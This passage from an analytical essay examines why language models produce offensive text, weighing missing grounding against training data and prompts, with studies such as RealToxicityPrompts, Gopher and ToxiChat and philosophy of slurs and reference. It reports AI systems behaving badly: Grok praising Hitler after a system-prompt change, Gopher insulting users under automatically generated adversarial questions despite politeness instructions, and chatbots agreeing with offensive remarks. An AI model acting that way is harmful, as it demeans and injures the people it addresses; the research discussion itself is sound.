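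The formula also suggests that the two kinds of missing grounding aren't equally important here. Reference matters because Tom has to know that the slur names people like Dana, but a careful reader could learn this from text alone, since Dana said in her post that she uses a wheelchair and plenty of text connects the slur with wheelchair users. The expected hurt, h, is harder to learn because people learn it largely from how others react to them, and a base model doesn't experience those reactions. So the production claim is more plausible as a claim about listeners than as one about referents.

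### People who know exactly whom they insult

People are an obvious test of this mechanism because they have grounding and still insult each other often. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) reports that insult-detection software identified 26,298 users who had posted personal insults in a selection of Reddit forums between November 2019 and April 2020. The researchers wanted a detector with few false alarms because they were looking for people to whom an automated bystander could reply. Some of those users may have misjudged a joke, but it is hard to believe that most of them failed to foresee that an insult would be unwelcome.

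The count shows that people can know their target and still insult them, though it doesn't show how often people insult each other compared with models. The formula accounts for such insults through the value of λ. Someone who doesn't care about Dana has a λ of zero and writes the slur one time in 50, exactly like the model. Someone who wants to hurt her has a negative λ, so a better understanding of what hurts her makes the abuse worse. If his λ is −1, he writes the slur about three times in four.

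A person can also know a word, foresee that it will hurt people, not want to hurt them, and still say it. At the British film awards in February 2026, the campaigner John Davidson shouted the N-word while two Black actors, Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, were on stage. Davidson has Tourette syndrome, a neurological condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds. He explains in TheWrap's *Tourette’s Advocate John Davidson Says He Is ‘Mortified’* (2026) that he left the auditorium early because he knew his tics were causing distress. The Open University's *When words escape control* (2026) attributes swearing tics to faulty inhibition in the brain, which may make the taboo words that people normally suppress more likely to come out.

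These cases show that the check in the reconstruction has three parts: the speaker must be able to tell what will hurt, want to avoid it, and have control over what comes out. The users who posted deliberate insults did not want to avoid hurting people, and Davidson, who has Tourette's, lacked control. This does not make a person with Tourette's resemble a chatbot. Missing grounding, as the critics describe it, deprives a model only of the ability to tell what will hurt.

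Avoiding offensive words doesn't require knowing what they mean either. A child can obey "we don't say that word" for years before learning what the word means, and a list of banned words works the same way.

These cases don't refute the production claim, which is only about what is more likely, but they do narrow it to speakers who would rather not hurt anyone and can control their words. Among those speakers, the ones who are better at telling what hurts will presumably offend less. A base model probably doesn't belong in that group, because next-token training rewards it for matching the text, whether the text is kind or cruel. Adding grounding alone would give the model an estimate of h, but nothing would make it use that estimate in Dana's favour.

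### From biased text to injured readers

The claim about harm comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" by Bender and colleagues. Their account of what may happen when companies show people generated text begins with the training data. People in privileged positions write a disproportionate share of the text that developers collect, so it carries their biases. These include slurs, contested labels such as "illegals" for undocumented immigrants, and subtler patterns. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", for example, involves no taboo word but presents her as a child who can't control her emotions. A model trained on such text picks up these associations and reproduces or even amplifies them.

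The next step in the argument is that when readers see fluent text, they assume a person meant it and will take responsibility for it. Dana sees a username and a sentence and concludes that one of her neighbours despises her.

Several harms can then follow. Dana may suffer psychologically. Bender and colleagues mention microaggressions, small slights that add up, and stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they might confirm a stereotype about their own group. Other people on the forum may have a prejudice reinforced and go on to treat disabled people worse. The forum's reputation may suffer because it appears to be the source. Someone may also collect the thread as training data for the next model. Bender and colleagues expect more acute harms from openly abusive language like the slur, possibly including violence.

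In this account, the data explain why the model wrote the slur. Missing grounding explains only why Dana is wrong to conclude that a neighbour despises her. It doesn't make the word hurt more. If a real neighbour had written the reply, her conclusion would have been true, but she would have been no better off. So the harm claim doesn't support the production claim or imply that a grounded author would be safer.

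Readers' mistakes matter more in some of the paper's other examples. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues warn that extremists could fill a recruitment forum with such posts to make a newcomer feel surrounded by like-minded people. This works only if the newcomer believes those people exist. In another example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him only because they took the translated words as his, though nobody had meant them.

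The paper also describes harms to people who never see a model's output. If a company uses a biased model to sort or classify text about people, the model's associations can affect decisions about them.

### Whether words that nobody meant can hurt

Bender and colleagues say that harms follow whether or not the text is labelled as AI-generated, but this is not obvious. If the reply to Dana had been labelled, she would have had no reason to think that a neighbour despised her, and much of the injury they describe depends on that belief. For the labelled reply to harm her as well, the word would have to hurt for some other reason.

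The incident at the film awards suggests that words can hurt people even when the speaker doesn't intend them. The organisers had told the audience before the ceremony, and repeatedly during it, that Davidson was in the room and that they might hear strong language or involuntary noises. The next day, BAFTA (2026) stated that his tics were unintentional and in no way reflected his beliefs, but still apologised for language that "carries incomparable trauma and pain for so many". The Open University separates harm from blame in this case. A slur gets much of its force from a history of people using it to demean others, and listeners who have lived with that history may be hurt even when the speaker deserves no blame.

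This evidence comes from one event, and an apology doesn't measure how much anyone was hurt. Some television viewers may also have taken the shout as deliberate at first. But many people in the hall had good reason to know that nobody meant it, and the organisers still thought those people had been harmed.

The philosophers of language Stojnić and Lepore (2025) argue more generally, in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, that a slur can hurt without anyone meaning it. They reject all theories on which a slur offends because of its meaning, for instance because it says or implies that members of a group are contemptible. Most theories of slurs are of this kind. Instead of printing real slurs, they use "mudblood", the slur in the Harry Potter books for wizards with non-magical parents.

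Stojnić and Lepore argue partly from contradiction. A speaker who says that something lasted two weeks but not a fortnight contradicts himself, because he denies part of what he has just said. If "mudblood" meant that such wizards were contemptible, then "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods" should be a contradiction too. It isn't, but it is still offensive. They think a speaker can deny any other meaning proposed for the slur without contradiction, and the slur will still be offensive.

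A slur also offends in places where a word's meaning normally has no effect. "Hermione is not a mudblood" is still offensive, and so is a sentence that only counts the letters in "mudblood". Someone who counts the letters in an ordinary word like "Italian" says nothing about Italians.

Stojnić and Lepore's most striking evidence concerns words that aren't slurs. A teacher caused outrage in class by saying a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like the N-word, although he had explained beforehand what he was about to say and what it meant. In Australia, Krispy Kreme withdrew an advertisement and apologised because replacing letters in "congratulations" with doughnuts had left part of the word looking like a racial slur. Stojnić and Lepore don't judge whether people were right to be offended, but they argue that people would hardly debate the matter if the words had no sting. According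 to a summary of his talk in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *London Lectures*, Lepore attributes the offence to negative associations triggered by a slur's written or spoken form.

Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, objects that the sound or spelling of a slur gives offence because people recognise it as a particular word. This seems to explain most cases naturally, but the Mandarin example is harder to explain this way, because the students had been told they were about to hear a different word.

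The two sides lead to much the same result for generated text. If a slur hurts because of its form, a system that has learned only form can produce everything needed to hurt someone. If someone must recognize the word for it to hurt, the human reader does. Either way, the slur can hurt Dana even when the reply has a label on it.

This doesn't extend to all offensive text. "People like you should stay at home" contains no taboo word. It hurts Dana mainly because she takes it as somebody's opinion of her, and it probably loses some of its force if she learns that nobody holds that opinion. A threat depends even more on having someone behind it. So the reader's belief in an author, which is central to the account by Bender and colleagues, probably matters least for slurs and more for ordinary insults and threats.

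### Insults as acts

Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the 1950s, offers a way to describe harm from generated text without deciding whether a model means anything. Austin distinguished the words someone says (the locution), what the person does in saying them (the illocution), and the effects that follow (the perlocution). The standard example is "Can you pass the salt?" The illocution is a request, and the perlocution might be that the listener passes the salt or refuses.

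*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models, treating the output as the act and the harm as its effect. It classifies slurs, general insults and comparisons with animals or children as ways of demeaning people. The central harm is that such output strengthens an existing social hierarchy. It can also change what people believe about a group and make members of that group feel hurt. Given this distinction between act and effect, developers can look for demeaning output in a model's text, but they have to study people to learn how it affects them.

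An illocution normally depends on what a speaker is trying to do, but Corvi and colleagues deny that language models try to do anything. They therefore base the meaning of generated text on uptake, the process by which a listener recognises what an utterance is for. The reply to Dana demeans her because people who know the conventions of English will take it that way. On this account, a text's meaning comes from its human readers, which fits the harm claim well.

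It fits less well with another part of their theory. They say that a hierarchy is strengthened when a system generates the output. This makes sense in a chat, where the user reads the answer as it appears. But if a program generates a million abusive sentences and nobody reads them, there has been no uptake, and it is hard to see what hierarchy the sentences could have strengthened.

Other writers treat the model itself as performing acts. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has made an assertion, and so has presented itself as being in a position to know. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that some philosophers think language models can't perform speech acts at all, while others think assertions may be the only kind they can perform. Even on the second view, a bare slur from a model would be unlikely to count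 as a speech act, because someone who shouts a slur usually expresses contempt without asserting anything.

Dana is hurt whichever side of this dispute is right, because words can affect a listener even if the speaker doesn't have the right kind of mind. The dispute matters more for threats. Corvi and colleagues discuss a proposal that conversational systems should never make promises or threats, partly because the systems can't follow through after the conversation ends. A reader who knows this has less reason to fear a machine's threat, but she may not know it, and she can't rule out that a person is using the machine to threaten her.

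Researchers could test how much the hurt from an insult depends on believing that a person wrote it. They could show people the same insults, tell half the readers that a person wrote them and half that a program did, and compare how hurt they feel. They could also check whether the difference is smaller for slurs than for other insults, as the philosophical argument suggests.

The available research on robots addresses this only indirectly. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 24 participants gave their views on rude exchanges between people and robots. Twenty generally disapproved of people being rude to rude robots, mainly because it could affect other people or the rude person's own character. One participant pointed out that a robot has no emotions but that others nearby can still hear the exchange. These opinions suggest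 that people count bystanders among those whom rudeness can harm, but they come from a very small group and concern insults to a machine, so they don't show how it feels when a machine insults a person.

### Who answers for the words

Bender and colleagues also connect the risks of generated text to the fact that it can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. Tay was an early example. Microsoft apologised but blamed a coordinated attack by users. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) explains why it is hard to trace blame to what a system learned after its release. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and if bad behaviour results from thousands of small things a system has picked up, it may be impossible to say where it learned any of them.

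But a lack of intent doesn't by itself mean that nobody is accountable. Nobody meant the slur at the film awards, and two organisations answered for it within a day. BAFTA took "full responsibility" for putting its guests in that position. The BBC apologised for leaving the word in its broadcast, which aired two hours after the ceremony began, and said it would remove the word from its streaming service, according to Michigan Public's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026). The Open University argues that responsibility in such a case lies less with the speaker than with institutions that could have foreseen the problem and edited the recording.

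The owner of Dana's forum is in a similar position. He chose a base model, let it post without review and gave it a username that made it look like a neighbour. Dana has nobody to complain to because the owner hid the program, and he could fix that without grounding the model.

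## The rival explanation from training data and prompts

The slur in the reply to Dana has a simpler explanation than missing grounding. People on forums often used that word for disabled people, and developers collected those forums as training data. Dana's complaint resembled posts that had drawn such replies, so the slur was fairly probable after it. On this view, a model trained only to match the same text would have written the slur just as often even if it had represented wheelchairs, buses and Dana very accurately.

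Researchers can test whether training data and prompts explain offensive output. If they do, training on less offensive text should make a model's output less offensive even without more grounding, and a more hostile prompt should make the same model produce more hostile text.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The best-known measurements come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They are now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested were text-only base models that nobody would deploy today, but the strict grounding argument is about systems of this kind. The paper tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, and counted CTRL as two models because it used CTRL in two ways, for a total of five. CTRL's developers had put a marker before each training text to show its source, so a user can get text that resembles a web page or a Wikipedia article by starting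 with the right marker.

Each model first wrote 10,000 short texts with no prompt, and Perspective scored them for toxicity. All five models produced a text that scored above 0.5 within 100 texts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. The highest score in a batch of 100 GPT-2 texts averaged 0.65. GPT-1, which was trained on books, reached high scores soonest, and the team found a lot of toxic text in those books. CTRL with the Wikipedia marker had significantly lower maximum scores than the others.

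The same model, CTRL, generated both the Wikipedia text and the web pages, with a different marker in front of each. Changing the marker was enough to make its output much cleaner, so the comparison is better evidence about context than about training data. Gehman and colleagues treat the Wikipedia result as evidence that models acquire toxicity from their training data, and at one point they mistakenly describe this model as trained on Wikipedia alone. Training data still matters, because the marker only works if encyclopedia articles followed it in training.

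For the second part of the study, the team took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose 25,000 from each quarter of the range of toxicity scores, which made offensive sentences far more common in the sample than they are online. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. Each model continued each prompt 25 times, and the team counted how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity.

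This happened 82% to 90% of the time with toxic prompts, depending on the model, and still happened 44% to 60% of the time with harmless ones. The Wikipedia marker now made little difference. CTRL produced a toxic continuation for 44% of harmless prompts with the Wikipedia marker and 50% with the web marker.

Some prompts were much riskier than others. For 1,225 of them, all five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9. Many of these prompts were already offensive, but some were inoffensive fragments that ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". The data explanation would predict this, because people often finish "full of" with an obscenity, and a model can do the same without any view of the person under discussion.

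The team also examined GPT-2's training data. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to and had used a blocklist to exclude links from some offensive forums. Even so, 4.3% of the documents scored 0.5 or more. At least 63,000 had also been linked from forums that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 40,000 of those came from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. These were mostly pages that members had shared, such as news articles, rather than their own posts.

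### One in 250, or nearly certain

The 48% figure for harmless prompts describes the worst of 25 attempts, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's output was offensive. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler figure for Gopher, a text-only base model from DeepMind with 280 billion parameters. Of 25,000 texts that Gopher wrote without a prompt, 0.4% scored above 0.5, compared with 0.8% of its training text.

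If a share p of a model's texts is offensive and the texts are independent, the chance of at least one offensive text among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.004, the chance of at least one offensive text is about 10% for 25 texts, 33% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. Rae and colleagues measured 15% for 25 texts, so the formula is only a rough guide here. A model that writes 249 harmless texts out of 250 can therefore still be almost certain to write something offensive within a day of ordinary use.

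By the same formula, someone who drew 100 passages at random from Gopher's training data, where 0.8% of passages are offensive, would have a 55% chance of finding at least one offensive passage. People wrote most of those passages. Passing 0.5 within 100 unprompted texts is therefore roughly what one should expect from a model that imitates human writing on the web, and not a sign of a defect specific to machines.

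The figures count against the idea that missing grounding causes abuse on its own. If it did, a model should be more offensive than the people it learned from, but Gopher was less offensive. Part of the drop may come from the sampling procedure, which discarded the least likely tokens at each step and so probably removed some rare slurs. Still, there is no sign of an increase, and six models in the same family, from 44 million parameters up, all scored between 0.4% and 0.6%.

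*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), however, cites work on image labelling in which models showed more gender bias than the datasets they had learned from. Those models had access to images, so amplifying bias doesn't seem to be limited to systems that lack them.

Prompts changed Gopher's output far more than size did. The larger models matched the tone of a prompt more closely. In one example, the prompt called a politician a racist and a sexist. The smallest model was too weak to follow the sentence and produced a garbled news story with a score of 0.10, while Gopher continued with "and a homophobe, and a xenophobe" and kept going.

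The same ability can also limit toxicity. When the team put a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant before the conversation, toxicity stopped rising with model size, and for most prompts it fell slightly. This was not reliable, though, because other researchers used automatically generated questions to get Gopher to insult users under the same instructions. Its replies sometimes mentioned the rule before breaking it.

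### Changing the text and keeping the model

These comparisons don't establish whether the training text causes the difference, since models with different data usually differ in other ways too. Two teams ran a better test by training the same model on different text.

Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, giving one copy documents with low toxicity scores and another copy documents with high ones. In the 2021 DeepMind study described in the first section, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained new copies from scratch on versions of C4 that excluded every document above a certain toxicity score. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, removed 78% of the documents.

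The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 texts scores above 0.5.

| Study | Training text | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2's original data | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| | plus non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| | plus toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Welbl and colleagues | C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| | C4, strictest filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |

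The two altered copies of GPT-2 provide the best evidence for the data explanation. One wrote something offensive in 9% of batches and the other in 93%, although neither had seen a referent or had a listener. Missing grounding may contribute to offensive text, but it can't explain this difference, because both copies had equally little grounding.

The choice of data also mattered more than the size of the model. Rae and colleagues compared three models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Without a prompt, the model trained on C4 had a 12% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, compared with 19% for the model trained on Gopher's data and 42% for GPT-2. Within the Gopher family, the chance stayed between 13% and 20%, although the largest model was more than 6,000 times the size of the smallest. Chang and Bergen report that size also had no effect in other studies and think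 toxic web text is the likely reason.

The last column of the table shows that even after the strictest filter, toxic prompts drew a toxic continuation 41% of the time. A classifier misses some abuse, and a hostile prompt indicates what kind of text the model is continuing, often with an example of the vocabulary. When Gehman and colleagues blocked words instead of removing documents, by setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and obscenities to zero, GPT-2's unprompted figure only fell from 33% to 27%.

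Welbl and colleagues found that filtering also made their models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in dialects such as African-American English. A filter that relies on a biased classifier will remove some friendly writing about wheelchair users along with the abuse. The resulting model may insult Dana less often but also be worse at talking to her. Experiments from 2025 suggest that some toxic text in the training data can make offensive output easier to remove later, so the cleanest data may not be the best starting point.

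### Why chatbots agreed with offensive remarks

A reply can be offensive without containing an offensive word. If someone posts a sneer about religious people and a chatbot thanks the poster for saying what it was thinking, a classifier given only the reply will not flag it. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Just Say No* using ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit conversations. They added replies from GPT-3 and from DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2's design and trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Five people labelled each conversation, marking which comments were offensive and which earlier comments each comment agreed with.

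The Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and only 13% of harmless ones. The two models had learned the same tendency more weakly, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. The exact percentages are uncertain because the labellers often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement, and the team accepted a label if two of the five chose it. But an automated count over five million threads also found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with harmless ones.

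Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so those who reply tend to be the ones who approve. If so, the training data gives a misleading picture of how listeners respond. Suppose 100 people read an insult: 90 are disgusted and say nothing, six applaud and four object. A model trained on the thread learns from six replies in favor and four against.

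This connects the data explanation to the grounding argument. The critics say a base model gets no reactions from listeners to its own words. ToxiChat suggests that the recorded reactions to other people's words are skewed in a way that makes abuse look welcome, so a model could learn everything Reddit data contains about how people respond to insults and still get it wrong.

The study also shows that a model trained on word-filtered data can still write offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases before training, but 179 of its 2,000 replies were offensive. As a result of the filtering, only 3% of its offensive replies contained a term from a list of swear words and slurs, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for the Reddit users.

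Overall, the human comments were more offensive than the models' replies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had picked half of the threads for ending in a comment that a classifier labeled offensive. Still, the Reddit users did not lack grounding, and the models copied their pattern.

### Prejudice as part of what words mean

So far the data explanation has been about offensive words and replies, which a careful developer might hope to remove. But Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016; published in *Science* in 2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, argue that ordinary text carries prejudice too. They studied GloVe, a method that gives every word a vector based on which other words appear near it. GloVe can't generate text, but language models learn their vectors from similar patterns.

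Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure hidden associations. People taking it sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists have found similar differences for race and gender.

Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with distances between vectors. They used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If A is a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word w is

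s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the first mean runs over the words a in A and the second over the words b in B. A positive score means that w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare flowers (X) with insects (Y), they calculated an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flowers score 0.15 on average, insects score −0.10, and the standard deviation across all the words is 0.15. Then d = 0.25 / 0.15, or about 1.7. Because a wider gap between the two groups also raises the standard deviation, d can't go much above 2.

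Caliskan and colleagues found the association between flowers and pleasantness in word vectors that GloVe learned from 840 billion tokens of web text. They also found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 0.72 for human volunteers who took an online version of the original test, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the first describes words and the second describes people.

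Some associations reflected facts. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of a job's name to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. GloVe learned these associations entirely from how people write, with no other information about the jobs. The method doesn't separate such facts from prejudices, because both are regularities in the use of words.

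Joanna Bryson, one of the three researchers, thinks a word's meaning may simply be how people use it. If so, Bryson (2016) writes in a blog post, AI that learns from large amounts of text will absorb every aspect of meaning, "including prejudice". Prejudice would then be part of what a competent learner learns. Her later post, *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)* (Bryson, 2017), adds that the result "goes completely against" the theories of embodiment behind her early work on a robot, because a system with no body had apparently learned from text alone that insects are icky.

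Bender and Koller think that text contains too little to teach meaning, whereas Bryson worries that it teaches more than anyone would want, including prejudice. They disagree partly because they define meaning differently. Someone who thinks meaning has to involve intents or referents can say that GloVe learned only associations. The finding that GloVe picked up prejudice from text holds under either definition.

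The result is more limited as evidence about offensive output, because a system can associate some names with unpleasant words without ever producing a sentence that insults anyone. Bryson points out that people have associations they don't act on all the time. She thinks human minds have an implicit part, which absorbs regularities from the culture, and an explicit part, with which people decide to behave better than their culture has taught them to.

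Bryson (2017), in *FAQ for our semantics paper*, recommends something similar for machines. She proposes that a system could draft sentences from what it has absorbed and then apply explicit rules, open to inspection, to "filter what actually gets said". A phone's keyboard already does a crude version of this. It suggests words because people have typed them before, but it never suggests certain words. Bryson is among the clearest defenders of the data explanation, and she too thinks that something besides the data has to restrain a system. Her filter needs people to write the rules, but it doesn't need grounding.

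### Grok in July 2025

A more recent case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people on the social network X. It is a very different kind of system, which has had post-training, accepts images and can search the web. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI published an explanation that weekend. According to the statement, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, the cause was an update to code that ran before the language model, and the model itself had nothing to do with it. For 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt,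 the standing text that a company places before every conversation. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. xAI said that another line had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

If this is accurate, it's close to an experiment. The language model began to praise Hitler after the text it was given changed, while the model itself, its training data, its access to images and whatever grounding it had stayed the same. xAI could then remove the code without changing the model.

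This account comes from the company, however, which had good reason to prefer a story about stray code to one about its model. It also leaves out the model's role. An instruction to match the tone of a post works only if the model can produce that tone and does not refuse, and a different model might have refused to match a Nazi's. PolitiFact reports that Musk put some of the blame on Grok the next day, saying it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The same article reports that Grok's account had already posted on the evening of 8 July that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. If so, the company's immediate remedy was a check on the output, much like Bryson's.

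Unlike a base model in training, Grok was also answering real people and could read their posts. It became more offensive because it adapted to them, much as Microsoft's Tay had nine years earlier. An audience is a safeguard only if its members object to offensive text, or if the system gives weight to those who do.

### Why nothing holds the words back

The critics can accept nearly all of this. Training data explains which offensive words are available to a model, and the prompt explains why one of them becomes likely. But the critics can still reply that neither explains why the model has no check of its own, like the concern for Dana that kept her neighbour Tom from posting the same slur.

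Supporters of the data explanation can answer that a model does what its training rewarded, so there is no need to cite a missing conscience. Next-token training rewards a model for continuing text the way people would, with the same restraint, and Gopher ended up writing offensive text half as often as the people whose text it was trained on.

That is a good answer to the claim that missing grounding causes offensive text by itself, but a weaker one to the claim about a missing check. Gopher's 0.4% is an average over texts written to nobody in particular, while the critics worry about cases like Dana's, where the model's reader differs from the people its training text was written for. RealToxicityPrompts doesn't test this either, because half a sentence from a web page has no addressee. ToxiChat comes closer because it uses actual conversations, and its likely explanation, that the people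 who mind an insult leave no text behind, supports the critics.

But a check need not involve grounding. A word filter doesn't, though it misses polite insults like those DialoGPT wrote, which a person who understood the target might catch. So the critics' best remaining claim is that grounding would provide a better check than a word list. The experiments on training data can't settle that, because they changed only the text. A test would have to keep the data and prompts fixed and change what the model learns about the people who read its words. Training on human ratings is the closest developers have come to this at scale.

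## The reply that text already carries reference and intention

Language models learn from text written by people who had seen coconuts and wheelchairs and who wanted something from their readers. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that the text therefore carries some of the reference and intention that Bender and Koller think a text-only model must lack. If this argument is right about reference, a failure to refer can't be the reason a model called Dana a slur.

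### Ants, Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crawling through sand at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

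Luke's word refers to Peano because he got the name from a community that uses it for Peano, and that use goes back to the man himself. Luke doesn't need to know anything about Peano. Suppose he has only ever seen the name in a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His one real belief about "Peano" would then be true of Gödel and false of Peano, but his text would still be about Peano.

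Cases like this support externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what its user knows. Putnam and Saul Kripke developed it in the 1970s. Putnam pointed out that people who can't tell elms from beeches still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that seems exactly like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", yet the word would have referred to a different liquid on each planet.

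Now suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. According to the argument from form, the model's word "Peano" can't refer, because the model has only processed strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings are "forms with particular histories of referential use". The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who would be surprised to learn who Peano was.

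They don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community as Luke does, and they leave open whether belonging requires an intention to use words as the community does. They think any intention required can be very slight, since small children use words to refer without having thoughts about reference or communities. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

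Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and readers may credit him with reference for that reason. His case is better evidence that reference doesn't require the senses than that a model can refer.

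### The same slurs without the history

If externalism covers models, the slur in the reply to Dana refers to disabled people, just as it would if a neighbour had written it. In that case, missing reference can't explain why the model used it.

This also makes reference a less interesting explanation of what a model writes. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a critical reply from 2024, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. If the trails matched an ordinary model's training text letter for letter and training ran identically, the two models would have the same parameters and write the same slurs equally often. According to externalism, the ordinary model's words might still refer, while the other model's would not.

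So reference of this kind has no effect on output. That counts against the view that its absence causes abuse, and against the hope that its presence would prevent it. A critic who wants to explain behaviour by reference needs a different account of reference, on which systems that can refer have some ability that others lack.

### Is history enough?

In the 2025 reply *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history can't settle what the word refers to. An explanation often has to show why one thing is true rather than another. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in that history. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because water contains oxygen, so oxygen was also there every time anyone pointed at water and named it.

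Deferring to experts doesn't solve the problem. Chemists use "water" for slightly different substances depending on whether they want a warm bath for a reaction or a sample for a delicate measurement, so an ordinary speaker would have to defer only to the right uses.

The same difficulty arises for slurs. Everyone called by the slur in Dana's case was a human being, so the word's history involves human beings as much as it involves disabled people. If the slur names only disabled people, that is presumably because the people who used it had disabled people in mind.

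Kripke himself thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference turned out not to need them, but doubts that either is true. This is a good objection to the idea that a word's history alone is enough for it to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept much of it, because they already allow that a slight intention may be necessary.

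Baggio and Murphy complain that externalists choose convenient words as examples. A name like "Peano" can be traced back to a person, but it is unclear what "democracy" or "love" would be traced back to. Other words depend on the speaker's situation. "Here" usually means where the speaker is, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

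This matters for offensive text because so much of it is about "us" and "them". If a model tells Dana that "people like you don't belong here with us", the history of the word "us" doesn't determine who is supposed to be rejecting her. Dana will take it to mean the people of her town. Externalism therefore accounts for slurs and group names much better than it accounts for hostility in ordinary words.

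Baggio and Murphy also reject the idea that words refer at all. They think people refer by using words together with their intentions and internal models of the world. They suspect that neither humans nor machines directly connect words to things. Two years earlier, Murphy and Gary Marcus had argued that GPT-3's words lack the connection to the world that human language has. On the later view, even human words don't have that connection by themselves, so the difference between people and models has to lie in their minds.

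They also see a problem with denying that a model's words have anything to do with the world. Suppose the bot on Dana's forum writes, "Dana doesn't need that wheelchair." She will want to say this is false. If "Dana" in the bot's reply refers to nobody, the sentence is false only as readers interpret it. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can be about something, the way a summary of physics papers is about electrons, without the model referring to it. That would be enough for Dana to complain that the forum had published a falsehood about her.

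### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think the octopus story wrongly assumes that words get their meaning from their referents. The word "justice" has no obvious referent, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" at once although no such thing exists.

Even words for ordinary objects seem to depend on links to other concepts. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or print them larger than a house for enormous parcels, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as a stamp. People would accept all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to mail to get it delivered. Nobody has thought through all these possibilities in advance, so known examples can't determine the concept. When credit cards arrived, nobody had to learn separately that they could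 buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp was already linked to payment.

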